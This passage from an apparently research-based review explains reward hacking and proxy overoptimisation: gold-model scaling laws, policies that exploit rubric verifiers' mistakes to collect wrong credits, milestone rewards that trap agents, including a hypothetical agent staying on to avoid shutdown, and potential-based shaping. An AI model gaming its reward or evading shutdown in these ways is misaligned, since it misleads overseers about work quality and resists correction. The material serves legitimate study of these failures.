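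But the rule has to guard against a fall in return under every possible true reward within the angle, and under most of them the return would have kept rising. Suppose the true reward were 9 for circling and 1 for racing. This reward is also about 45 degrees from the proxy, on the other side. The rule would stop at the same point, with a true return of 5.4, although further training would have raised it to 9. We can't tell the two cases apart from the proxy alone.

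In the experiments, the rule prevented every fall in true performance. On average, it lost between 10% and 44% of the true reward, depending on the environment. The loss was smallest in the environments with random transitions, where the median was close to zero, and largest on the cliff walks. Karwowski and colleagues recommend the method mainly for cases where avoiding a fall in performance is essential. They also warn that the guarantee no longer holds if the true angle is larger than θ.

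Even a small underestimate of the angle can let training continue until the true return falls sharply. For example, an agent might choose among 10,000 actions, half of them truly worth 1 and half worth −1. The proxy scores every action correctly except one bad action, which it scores at 9. The angle between the two rewards is less than 6 degrees, because a single large error hardly changes it when thousands of other scores are right. Steepest ascent first eliminates the other bad actions, which raises the true return from 0 to almost 1, and then moves all the probability to the wrongly scored action, where the true return is −1. The rule stops training before this second stage if it uses the correct angle, but not if it uses an estimate of 4 degrees.

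It is less clear how well this account describes large neural networks. Karwowski and colleagues expect most training methods to follow roughly the path of steepest ascent, but their experiments used exact calculations on small problems. Each update to a language model changes parameters that affect its behaviour on many prompts at once. The model also never gives any word a probability of exactly zero, so it can only approach the boundary. Experiments on language models are needed to establish whether and when their true performance rises and falls in the same way.

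### The gold-model experiments

Measuring a fall in true performance during ordinary training from human feedback would require an enormous number of human judgements. In 2022 *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* avoided this by replacing the people with a *gold* reward model of 6 billion parameters, whose score counted as the true reward. The gold model compared 100,000 pairs of responses, and the researchers used most of these comparisons to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model of 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, using either best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning, and measured the gold score along the way.

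In both cases the gold score rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fitted the results:

best-of-n sampling: gold score = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (α − β × log d)

The coefficient α sets the initial rise, and β sets how fast the benefit declines. For best-of-n sampling, the KL divergence depends only on n and equals log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 5.9 for 1,000 samples. The researchers chose the first formula using data for up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. The second formula can't be right when the KL divergence is very close to zero, because its slope is infinite at zero.

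The published coefficients appear only in graphs, so the following curve for reinforcement learning uses invented values, α = 1 and β = 0.4. The proxy score is assumed to rise by 1.2 per unit of d, because the measured scores grew roughly in proportion to d.

| KL divergence | d | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 1.45 |
| 20 | 4.5 | 5.4 | 1.79 |
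| 64 | 8.0 | 9.6 | 1.35 |
| 100 | 10.0 | 12.0 | 0.79 |
| 225 | 15.0 | 18.0 | −1.25 |

The gold score peaks at a KL divergence of about 20 and falls back to zero at about 148. Neither point is visible in the proxy column. The curve is quite flat around its peak, so stopping a little late lowers the gold score only slightly, but a policy that trains for much longer ends up worse than it started.

Larger proxy reward models did better. Under reinforcement learning, α stayed the same for all sizes, while β shrank smoothly as the proxy grew. In the example, lowering β from 0.4 to 0.3 raises the peak from 1.79 to 3.09 and moves it from a KL divergence of 20 to 106. More training data also helped, although with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were hardly better than chance.

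A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from training than the smaller one because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at nearly the same KL divergence. A KL penalty made training settle earlier but did not raise the gold score at any given KL divergence, though the researchers suspected that this result depended on their settings. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling to achieve the same improvement, so a KL limit that is safe for one method may not be safe for the other.

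Normally distributed, independent errors can't explain the fall in the gold score. The researchers attribute most of it to extremal Goodhart, so periodically training a new reward model on the policy's latest responses should help. If the coefficients stay the same from round to round, splitting training into k rounds adds β × d × log k to the final gold score. Going from one round to two then adds as much as going from two to four, which fits the observation in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that further rounds of retraining bring diminishing gains.

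The smooth curves are averages over many prompts, and results for single prompts can look very different. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the best of 10 answers by proxy score was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 described a tornado and scored 0.90 and −0.34, and the best of 30,000 described a pothole and scored 0.95 and 0.55. The gold model thus scored the pothole above the usual answer, a sponge. The gold model is an imperfect stand-in for human judgement, and the experiments do not capture any errors it shares with its proxies.

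### Later scaling studies

Given a certain amount of feedback, how far should optimisation go? Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit from a simple model in which the true rewards of responses are normally distributed. A policy that stays within a KL divergence of K can raise the average true reward by at most √(2K) standard deviations. M comparisons, meanwhile, provide information about at most 2M responses, and the best of that many normal draws lies only about √(2 log M) standard deviations above the mean. The achievable gain is thus roughly proportional to

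√(the smaller of K and log M)

The KL limit should therefore grow with log M. With ten times as many comparisons, the permitted KL divergence should rise by only about 2.3, and raising it further risks optimising errors in the reward.

They tested the prediction with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, using between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and best-of-n sampling with up to 8,192 samples. The best gold score reached with M comparisons closely followed √(log M), which explained 95% to 99% of the variation. Plain log M fit almost as well, and slightly better for the smallest proxy with noisy labels, so the exact shape remains somewhat uncertain. But returns clearly diminish steeply, since √(log M) rises by only 40% when the data grows 500-fold, from the smallest amount to the largest. They reweighted or selected samples from a fixed policy and did no reinforcement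 learning. The larger datasets also covered more prompts, which may account for some of the improvement.

More accurate feedback doesn't always train a better policy. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) studies language models that judge which of two stories is better. The policy wrote pairs of stories, and direct preference optimisation (DPO) made the winning story of each pair more likely. DPO trains on such verdicts without a separate numerical reward. The gold standard was a judge with 32 billion parameters, trained on Reddit users' votes. Some of the smaller judges reasoned in writing before deciding, while others gave only a verdict.

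The reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge more often on a fixed set of human stories, yet in seven out of eight comparisons the policies trained with them reached a lower peak rating. With a reasoning judge of 4 billion parameters, the policy's gold rating rose to 803 and then fell to 501. These are Elo ratings, as in chess, and on the usual scale the policy at its peak would win about 85% of comparisons with its final version. When the same model served as the judge without being trained for it, the policy finished slightly higher, at 542. Extra training could even make a judge less useful. A version that agreed with the gold judge 79% of the time produced a better policy than a later version that agreed 82% of the time.

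Larger judges generally helped, even when they were larger than the policy. But larger policies peaked sooner under a reasoning judge. The 8-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 130 and the 4-billion-parameter one around step 320, while the two smallest were still near their best at the end of training. In the 2022 experiments, policy size hardly mattered, but those experiments compared only two sizes and measured progress by KL divergence, so the two findings may be compatible.

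Raychev and colleagues interpret their ratings cautiously. The gold judge belongs to the same model family as the smaller judges and gives only verdicts, so it may share the preferences of the smaller judges that also give only verdicts. When a different model compared the best outputs, the policies trained by verdict-only judges won 42 of 80 comparisons, which is too close to half to be conclusive. When one of these policies reached its peak rating, 94% of its stories began with the same line. Human readers are unlikely to have liked that as much as the gold judge did, so the true peak may have come earlier than the measured one.

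### Wrong credits in rubric-based training

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, looked more closely at what a policy learns as the two scores diverge. Their reward came from *rubrics*, lists of criteria for a good answer to a particular question. A language model, called the verifier, checks which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria it marks as met. Developers use rubrics to extend reinforcement learning to subjects such as medicine, where a program can't simply check the final answer.

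The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and scientific questions, using either a weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three frontier models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, checked the answers but did not influence the training. Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria the verifier had newly credited since the previous check and counted a credit as wrong if all three panel models rejected it.

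Under the weak verifier, the share of new credits that were wrong rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. The reward rose sharply, while the panel's score improved much less and then levelled off. Before training, wrong credits made up only about 10% of the weak verifier's judgements in medicine and 20% in science. Training therefore concentrated on the verifier's mistakes, as one would expect if real improvements became harder to find while errors remained easy to exploit. In medicine, the share of new credits that were wrong rose similarly for policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters.

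On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the policy trained with the weak verifier peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450. The decline didn't show in the policy's own reward, which kept rising until the end of training or very nearly. A better signal was how closely the policy's ordinary answers resembled those it gave when shown the rubric. In every run, this resemblance peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score.

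With the stronger verifier, the share of credits that were wrong stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. The HealthBench score was still improving at the end of training. The weak verifier gave about seven times as many wrong credits, but both verifiers made the same kinds of mistake in nearly the same proportions. They gave credit for a criterion with several parts when the answer covered only some of them, treated implied points as stated, or accepted a related point in place of the right one.

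Overall quality still fell when the model was trained with the stronger verifier. When the panel members compared answers using the rubric, they preferred the trained model to the original one on 85.8% of medical questions. Without the rubric, they preferred the original model on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers were about 1 point more complete, but 2.9 points less concise, 1.1 less relevant and 0.85 less factually correct. Compared with the weak verifier, the stronger one reduced the decline in overall quality from 2.26 points to 0.95 in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science.

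Mahmoud and colleagues think this happens because of what the rubrics reward. About 90% of the weight went to things an answer should contain, and less than 9% to being correct or leaving something out. A policy can meet many such criteria by writing longer answers with more claims, and during training the answers did become longer and contain more false claims. The evidence is only correlational, each configuration was trained only once, and the panel that judged the answers was not human. Still, a verifier that applies an incomplete rubric perfectly will reward wrong answers that meet its criteria.

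## What happens when a milestone is rewarded as if it were the goal?

Designers can be right about how to reach a goal and still write a bad reward. A racer has to pass the markers along a course in order to finish, so a designer might add a small reward for each marker to help the agent early in training. But a milestone is useful only if it leads to the goal, and the agent gets the reward either way. An agent that can collect the reward repeatedly may never go on to the goal, as happened with the CoastRunners boat and its three targets.

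### The bicycle that went in circles

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a goal. For the ride, they rewarded the agent for driving towards the goal. They borrowed this method, called shaping, from behavioural psychology, where trainers reward an animal for small steps towards a complicated behaviour.

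The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. In the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) quotes the researchers' explanation that the agent was rewarded for getting closer to the goal but was not penalised for moving away. On a circle with a radius of 30 metres, far from the goal, the bicycle gets about 60 metres closer during one half of each lap and moves the same distance away during the other half. If the reward is proportional to the distance gained, the agent is rewarded for about 60 metres of progress on each lap, even though it ends where it began.

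Klassen gives a small numerical example. A row of four positions ends at a goal worth 100. Each step subtracts 1 from the reward, and each step towards the goal adds a bonus of 3. Going straight to the goal from the first position earns 3 × (3 − 1) + 100 = 106. Going one step forward and one step back earns (3 − 1) − 1 = 1. The agent can repeat this forever, and after 107 round trips it has earned more than it would have by going straight to the goal.

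*Shaping* (Parr, 2024), another set of slides, describes the same problem in a football robot that gets a small reward for getting the ball. The robot vibrates against the ball, touching it continually, and never tries to score. A smaller bonus can help. In Klassen's row, the round trip loses more reward than it gains if the bonus is below 2. But the safe size depends on the environment, and Parr says such rewards are tricky to balance in practice.

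### A three-state example

How small does a milestone reward have to be before it is safe? Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, built a very simple environment in which the answer can be "almost zero". It has three states:

- a *common state*, with a reward of 0 per step;
- a *milestone*, with a reward of −1;
- an *end goal*, with a large reward M.

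In each state the agent can choose to move or to stay. Moving out of the common state succeeds only with a small probability ε at each step, while moving from the milestone always leads to the end goal. From the end goal, the agent returns to the common state whichever action it chooses, so it can stay indefinitely in the common state or at the milestone, but not at the end goal. The true reward of a policy is its average reward per step over an unlimited run.

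With M = 20 and ε = 1/100, an agent that always moves spends an average of 100 steps in the common state, then one step at the milestone and one at the end goal. A cycle lasts 102 steps on average and earns 20 − 1 = 19, so the average per step is 19/102, or about 0.19, which is the best any policy can do. The worst policy goes to the milestone and stays there, for an average of −1.

Now suppose the designers know that the milestone leads to the end goal, and their proxy gives a reward of 1 there instead of −1. The proxy is otherwise correct.

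| Policy | Time at the milestone | Time at the end goal | True reward per step | Proxy reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always move | 1% | 1% | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| Stay in the common state | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Go to the milestone and stay | 100% | 0% | −1 | 1 |

The policy with the highest proxy reward has the lowest true reward. The proxy gives twenty times as much reward for a step at the end goal as for a step at the milestone, but an agent that goes to the end goal must then return to the common state and wait another 100 steps.

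In the extended version of their paper, Marklund and colleagues give the general condition. Staying at the milestone is the best policy under the proxy if the proxy pays more there than in the common state and

proxy at milestone > (proxy at common state + ε × proxy at end goal) / (1 + ε)

With these numbers the threshold is about 0.198, so the agent gets stuck even if the milestone's reward is only a hundredth of the end goal's. Adding only 1 to the true reward of −1 would do no harm, because staying would then earn 0 and always moving would earn about 0.196.

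The geometry of the previous section explains why such a small error matters. The shares of time that a policy can spend in the three states form a triangle, with one of the three policies in the table at each corner. The triangle is very flat because no policy can spend more than 1/102 of its time at the end goal. The directions in which the true reward and the proxy reward increase differ by only about 5 degrees, compared with 46 in the simplified boat race. Yet along the triangle's long upper edge, the proxy reward rises towards the milestone while the true reward falls. When the set of possible behaviours is this flat, optimising the proxy can therefore reduce the true reward even if the angle between them is small.

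### Mixing reward with value

The designers confused reward with value. The *value* of a state is the total reward an agent can expect from there onwards if it acts as well as possible. In an unlimited run that total is infinite, so Marklund and colleagues count only the amount by which future rewards exceed the long-run average. With the value of the common state set to 0, the milestone has a value of 18.63 and the end goal 19.81. An agent at the milestone has skipped an average wait of 100 steps, each worth 0.186. The milestone is therefore almost as valuable as the end goal, although being there is unpleasant in itself.

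Marklund and colleagues say that a proxy *conflates* reward and value if, apart from a change of scale or a constant, it is a blend of the two:

proxy = (1 − β) × reward + β × value

The degree of conflation, β, is greater than 0 and at most 1. With β = 0.1, the three states have rewards of 0, 0.96 and 19.98, almost exactly the proxy rewards in the table. The agent starts to prefer the milestone at a β of about 0.06.

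Their main theorem is that any fixed degree of conflation, however slight, is enough to produce the worst outcome in this environment if M is large enough and ε small enough. Every policy that maximises the proxy then averages −1. In such cases the critical β is roughly ε + 1/M. With M = 1,000 and ε = 1/1,000, blending in 0.2% of value is enough to make the best policy under the proxy the worst under the true reward.

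They trace this sensitivity to two properties of the environment. Some states offer high reward, but the agent cannot visit them often. Other states have high value and the agent can visit them often, but the reward there is well below average. Many tasks seem to fit this description, because finishing a task usually ends it, while a preparatory step can often be repeated.

Marklund and colleagues' clearest case from actual training is the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, in experiments that Ibarz and colleagues published in 2018. The agent, trained on a learned reward, had to climb a ladder on the way to a key. It climbed to the top rung and stayed there. Completing the level would have ended the game and with it all further reward. A video of the run shows a high proxy reward as the agent climbs, which suggests that the learned reward included the ladder's value as a route to the key. In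 another game, Private Eye, the agent moved left and right below a window where a suspect was hiding. Marklund and colleagues see a similar pattern there, but they note that the learned reward may also have been high for near misses, because the agent sometimes jumped at the suspect and missed. They treat this as a different error.

The other examples from Marklund and colleagues are hypothetical. An AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder might earn reward whenever a patient resists a compulsion for a minute, which is a normal early step in treatment. A cured patient would leave and bring no more reward, so the therapist could do best by repeating the one-minute exercise forever. Someone would presumably notice and correct this, but they expect that the therapist might then get stuck at another milestone. They also imagine an agent whose designers want it to shut down and whose proxy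 rewards steps towards shutting down, so that it can keep earning reward only by staying on.

The theorem covers only the three-state environment, and Marklund and colleagues leave a general version to future work. They also think their definition of conflation is probably too strict for real settings, where a learned reward is unlikely to be an exact blend of reward and value. The theorem is about the policy that maximises the proxy, and training may stop well before it finds that policy. The example shows that a small amount of conflation can be enough, but it doesn't show how often real environments are this sensitive.

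### Learning a reward from people's choices

A proxy can contain value even if nobody adds a milestone reward on purpose. Marklund and colleagues give the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream while an AI assistant watches. She may like vegetables better, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health, and the assistant can't tell which from her choice alone. It should cook vegetables more often if she likes them, but look for a healthier ice cream if she eats them only for her health.

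The usual way to learn a reward from people has the same problem. People see two short clips of behaviour and choose the one they prefer, and a program fits a reward function to the choices on the assumption that

P(first clip preferred) = σ(total reward in first clip − total reward in second clip)

where σ, the logistic function, turns a difference of 0 into a probability of 50% and a large positive difference into a probability near 100%. This assumes that people judge only what happens during the clip. Marklund and colleagues think it more plausible that people also consider where the clip leaves the agent. In their model, people add up the rewards before the final state and then add the value of the final state.

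Suppose each clip shows a single step and both clips start from the same state. The reward of the starting state cancels out, so people's choices depend only on the difference in value between the two states where the clips end. The program treats this as a difference in reward. Marklund and colleagues prove that if the data are unlimited and the comparisons link all the states to one another, the learned reward equals the value function plus a constant, which is complete conflation (β = 1).

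In the three-state example, the program would learn rewards of 0, 18.63 and 19.81. Staying at the milestone would then bring 18.63 per step, while always moving would bring only 0.38, so the best policy under the learned reward would again average −1 in true reward. This result holds for every ε between 0 and 1, provided M is larger than (1 + ε + ε²)/(1 − ε²), which is about 1.01 when ε is 1/100, so the end goal does not have to be rare or very valuable.

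Longer clips contain more of the actual reward, so the program learns some mixture of reward and value. According to Marklund and colleagues, this still leads to severe misalignment, and they suspect that separating the two perfectly may be too difficult. Their model assumes that people know the true value of every state, which real people don't. But there is some evidence that people consider future outcomes when they give feedback. Marklund and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Ho and colleagues, in which people often based their feedback on how an action compared with the best one available rather than on its immediate reward.

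### Rewarding changes in value

The obvious remedy for the bicycle is to take away as much reward for driving away from the goal as the agent gets for driving towards it. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, developed this into a general method called *potential-based shaping*. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its *potential*, which might express how close the state is to the goal. When the agent goes from state s to state s′, it receives its normal reward plus the bonus

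F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. The bonus is the discounted potential of the next state minus the potential of the current one.

Now add up the bonuses over T steps, discounting each one as usual:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and so does γ²Φ(s₂), and so on. The sum telescopes, which means that everything cancels except the two ends:

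total bonus = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the episode ends, the designer sets the potential of the final state to 0. If it goes on forever and γ is below 1, γᵀ approaches 0. Either way, the bonuses add up to −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started. They therefore change every policy's return by the same amount, so the best policy remains the best. As Klassen notes, a nearly optimal policy also remains nearly optimal.

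An agent therefore gains nothing extra by going in loops. In Klassen's row of positions, potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 give a bonus of 3 for a step forward and −3 for a step back. A round trip earns (3 − 1) + (−3 − 1) = −2, which is the penalty for two steps. With discounting, the bonuses around a single loop may not add up to zero, but the total over the whole run is still −Φ(s₀), so the agent can't increase it by repeating the loop.

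The same calculation works from any state along the way. Shaping lowers the expected return of every action in state s by the same amount, Φ(s), so the differences between those returns do not change. *Reward Shaping* (2025), a set of lecture notes, points out that the advantage function therefore stays the same. The notes also credit Porteus with a similar result in 1975, long before it became known in reinforcement learning.

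The table below uses the three-state example to compare two proxies. One gives the agent a reward equal to the value of its current state, and the other adds the change in value to the true reward. Rewards are not discounted, and figures for moving from the common state are averages over success and failure.

| State and action | True reward | Value paid as a reward | True reward plus change in value |
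|---|---|---|---|
| Common state, stay | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Common state, move | 0 | 0 | 0.19 |
| Milestone, stay | −1 | 18.63 | −1 |
| Milestone, move | −1 | 18.63 | 0.19 |
| End goal, return | 20 | 19.81 | 0.19 |

Rewarding the agent with the value of its current state ruins the policy, because the agent receives 18.63 for every step it spends at the milestone. If the values serve as a potential instead, the agent earns the change in value. It then receives the 18.63 once, on arrival, and loses it again over the rest of the cycle, so staying at the milestone brings −1 per step, as it should. The values make an ideal potential because each correct action also brings 0.19 immediately, on average, which lets the agent find the best policy without looking ahead.

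Subtracting 0.19 from the last column gives the advantage of each action under the best policy, which is zero for correct actions and negative for mistakes. Marklund and colleagues report that Knox and colleagues (2024) studied learned rewards of this kind. Using the exact advantage as the reward preserves the best policy, but agents did poorly in a set of tests when the learned reward only approximated it. This is presumably because correct actions get zero reward, so a small positive error on a repeatable action can let an agent accumulate reward by looping. An error in a potential can't do that, because the sum telescopes for any potential, however inaccurate.

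### In what sense the form is necessary

Ng and colleagues also proved a kind of converse, that only bonuses of this form are safe in general. The reasoning is simplest without discounting. If the bonuses around some loop add up to more than zero, one can construct an environment where the loop is easy to repeat and the goal is worth little, so the agent does best by looping. If they add up to less than zero, one can construct an environment where the real task requires going around the loop, and the bonuses can discourage the agent from doing so.

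That leaves bonuses that add up to zero round every loop. Any two routes from a fixed starting state to a state s each form a loop when joined to the same route back. Both loops add up to zero, so the two routes must earn the same total bonus, which we can call Φ(s). The bonus for any single step is then the difference in Φ between the two states it connects, which makes it a potential-based bonus.

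Ng and colleagues say that other changes to the reward may lead to worse policies "unless further assumptions are made" about the environment. A bonus of a different form can be harmless in a particular environment, as with the bonus of 1 that merely cancelled the cost of the milestone. According to *Reward Shaping*, the original proof assumed that the environment's transitions could be anything, and Jenner and colleagues later proved a similar converse under weaker assumptions. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) describes all the changes to a reward that preserve the best policies in a given task. Designers often turn to reinforcement learning because they don't know how their environment behaves. They would need that knowledge to use the larger set of changes, but the potential-based form is safe without it.

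### The limits of shaping

The guarantee covers which policy is best, but not how quickly training finds it. Speed depends on choosing a good potential. The ideal one is the value function, but that is roughly what the agent is trying to learn, so designers have to guess. In one experiment by Ng and colleagues that Klassen describes, an agent crosses a grid where each move goes in the intended direction 80% of the time and in a random direction otherwise. A move towards the goal therefore makes roughly 0.8 squares of progress on average, and each step gives a reward of −1, so they set the potential to minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8. For example, a square 8 steps from the goal has a potential of −10.

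In another experiment, the agent had to pick up four numbered flags in order before going to the goal. The potential rose by a fixed amount with each flag, which is a safe form of milestone reward. The potential could depend on the agent's progress because the state recorded which flags it had already collected. If the designer had instead rewarded every touch of a flag, the agent could have earned reward by touching the same flag repeatedly, as the football robot did with the ball.

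A bad potential can slow learning. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, studied methods such as Q-learning, in which the agent keeps an estimate of the return from each action in each state. He proved that adding the shaping bonus has the same effect as raising the initial estimates by Φ(s) and leaving the reward alone. This explains why shaping is safe, since experience gradually corrects the initial estimates. But if the estimates start too low, the time to find a goal can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. Parr adds that a terrible potential can make the agent waste effort exploring the wrong places, though the damage is limited because the best policy stays the same.

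The claim in Parr's slides that "everybody changed how they do shaping" after the 1999 paper seems too strong, at least for robotics. In *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, Jeon, Heim and colleagues (2023) write that most successful reinforcement learning on robots has used direct bonuses for being in desirable states, which lack the guarantee that potential-based bonuses have. They compared the two approaches by teaching a simulated humanoid robot to run. The basic reward was mainly for following speed and turning commands. They added bonuses for an upright body, a body height of 0.60 metres and symmetrical leg joints, either directly or in potential-based form.

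When the researchers had tuned the weights, all versions learned to run about equally well, and the potential-based version learned only slightly faster. The versions differed more when the researchers varied the weight of each bonus from a tenth to ten times its tuned value. With large direct bonuses, the robot pursued the bonus at the expense of running. The bonus for an upright body was particularly harmful, because a running body naturally leans and sways. Performance changed far less with potential-based bonuses. Average body height showed a smaller effect of the same kind. The robot with direct bonuses ran at 0.596 metres, almost exactly the height the designers had guessed, and the one with potential-based bonuses ran at 0.639 metres.

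Even Jeon and colleagues gave up the strict guarantee. Their agent discounted future rewards by a factor γ of 0.99, but they left γ out of the bonus because including it made learning unstable. With γ included, a robot that stands still in a state with potential Φ receives (γ − 1)Φ at every step, which is a small penalty if Φ is positive and a small reward if it is negative. Leaving out γ makes the bonus for standing still zero, but the discounted sum of bonuses then no longer telescopes completely, and the agent keeps a reward of (1 − γ)Φ for each state it visits. This brings back the direct bonus for being in a valuable state, at a hundredth of its former size. It did no visible harm to the running robot, but in the three-state example 1% of the milestone's value is 0.19 per step, about a sixth of the roughly 1.2 needed to trap the agent there.

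Potential-based shaping also can't correct the reward it is added to. It preserves whichever policy was best before, so if designers supplemented the points in CoastRunners with a perfect potential for racing, the best policy would still be to circle in the lagoon.

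## Do intermediate rewards help or hurt when language models are trained?

Language models now attempt tasks with dozens or hundreds of steps, such as long proofs and programming jobs. A terminal reward gives little information about which steps were good, and on a hard task the model may never earn it, so milestone rewards are tempting despite their dangers.

### Why a terminal reward fades on long tasks

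Suppose a task has n steps, the model gets each one right with probability p, and only a fully correct attempt earns the reward. The chance of success is pⁿ. With p = 0.8, that is 11% for 10 steps, 1.2% for 20 steps and about 1 in 70,000 for 50.

A common training method, *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), has the model attempt the same task several times and compares each attempt's reward with the group's average to get its advantage. If all the attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. With eight attempts per group, this happens 91% of the time on 20-step tasks and almost always on 50-step tasks.

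*Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (Fu, Frans and colleagues, 2026) describes the problem using a signal-to-noise ratio, which compares the average training update with its random variation. If a reward of 1 arrives with a small probability q, its average is q and its standard deviation is about √q, so the ratio is also about √q. When a task has n steps and each succeeds with probability p, q = pⁿ, so the ratio shrinks exponentially as tasks get longer. In one of the paper's simulated tasks, a single success took more than 12 million attempts.

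With partial credit, the ratio shrinks much more slowly. If the whole attempt is rewarded with the fraction of subproblems it solved, the ratio falls only as 1/√n. If each step gets the credit for its own subproblem, the ratio falls no faster than 1/log n under the paper's assumptions. When the subproblems are independent, it even grows as √n, because each one gives the model more to learn from.

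### Credit for reaching points on a known solution

Progressive point matching needs one worked solution per task. A language model splits the solution into intermediate results, such as the lemmas of a proof. After each segment of an attempt, a judge model counts how many of these results the attempt has reached so far. The reward for a segment is the increase in that count. Proving the same lemma twice earns nothing extra, and the rewards for an attempt add up to its final count.

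This is close to potential-based shaping, except that shaping would take the credit back when an attempt fails. Fu and colleagues let failed attempts keep it, because otherwise all failed attempts would have the same total. But then an attempt that passes through many of the listed points and never reaches the final answer could outscore one that reaches it by a different route. They therefore give full marks to any attempt that reaches the final answer, even if it missed the listed points. They prove that the best policies under this rule are the same as under the terminal reward alone, provided that some policy reaches the answer practically every time.

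The proviso is demanding for hard tasks. Suppose a full solution earns ten points, with partial credit for progress. One policy solves the task 30% of the time and otherwise scores zero, so it averages 3 points. Another always earns 5 points but never solves the task. If the model can do no better than these two, training on partial credit favors the policy that never solves the task.

Fu and colleagues tested the method on synthetic mathematics problems whose length they could vary. They trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small model from Alibaba's open Qwen family, with several kinds of reward. These are the success rates after equal amounts of training, where length is the number of links between the given facts and the answer:

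| Reward | Length 8 | Length 16 | Length 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 13.4% | 5.6% | 5.6% |
| Final answer only | 68.4% | 8.4% | 9.1% |
| Judge's verdict on the logic of each segment | 32.9% | 7.5% | 8.0% |
| Points reached, credited to the whole attempt | 75.8% | 33.4% | 8.9% |
| Points reached, credited to each segment | 65.2% | 41.5% | 19.1% |

On the short problems, rewarding only the final answer worked slightly better than giving credit by segment. On the longer ones, the model learned very little from the final-answer reward, and at length 24 only credit by segment made much difference. Rewarding logically valid steps did worse than rewarding the final answer at every length, because a policy can earn this reward with valid steps that don't bring it closer to a solution.

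The gains were less impressive on real competition mathematics. Point matching beat final-answer rewards by 45.9% to 44.1% on held-out problems and by 37.9% to 35.4% on a 2025 Harvard–MIT contest, but lost by 53.5% to 56.0% on that year's AIME, an American school competition. It helped more on problems that the starting model had failed in all 16 attempts. Models trained on those problems with a limit of 4,000 tokens did at least as well as models trained with 8,000, when both were tested with 16,000. The model trained with 8,000 tokens could sometimes reach a correct answer and learned to guess early and stop, whereas the one trained with 4,000 never finished, so all its reward came from making progress.

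### Process reward models

Point matching requires a solution to every training problem. A *process reward model* is a learned model that scores each step of an attempt. Once trained, it can score attempts at problems that nobody has solved. Early versions relied on human feedback. Uesato and colleagues (2022) studied feedback on steps and on final answers in mathematical word problems, and Lightman and colleagues (2023) had annotators judge every step of many solutions to produce the widely used PRM800K dataset.

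The early successes came from choosing among finished answers. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, cite several studies, including Lightman's, in which process reward models picked better answers than a majority vote or a model that scored only the whole response. They also trained their own process reward model on PRM800K and tested it on a standard set of competition problems. A 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model solved 42.4% of the problems in a single attempt. With 1,024 attempts at each problem, the most common answer was right 57.4% of the time, and the attempt that the process reward model rated highest was right 62.6% of the time.

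Training a policy on the scores proved harder. Human labels for every step are expensive, so later researchers estimated the labels by having a model complete a solution many times from each step and counting how often it reached the right answer. In their survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) mention a finding that these estimated labels are often worse than human ones. The estimated labels also measure a value, the chance of eventual success, so using them as rewards repeats the mistake that Marklund and colleagues described.

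DeepSeek's 2025 report on R1, a model trained on automatically checked answers, listed process reward models among its unsuccessful attempts. Cheng and colleagues also cite the report on the danger that a policy will hack any reward from a neural network. They tried to find out why this happens so readily with step scores.

### Adding the step scores or taking the lowest

Reinforcement learning normally credits a step with the sum of all rewards from that step onwards. Negative scores mark mistakes, but if most steps get positive scores, a longer attempt can earn more just by having more steps. Summing also favours whichever kind of step scores well, as in an attempt from Cheng and colleagues' training where the model planned for three steps and then spent six trying to solve the problem.

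| Step | Type | Score | Credit by summing | Credit in minimum form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Planning | 0.97 | 2.54 | −0.14 |
| 2 | Planning | 0.75 | 1.57 | −0.19 |
| 3 | Planning | 0.99 | 0.82 | −0.23 |
| 4 | Solving | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.27 |
| 5 | Solving | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.32 |
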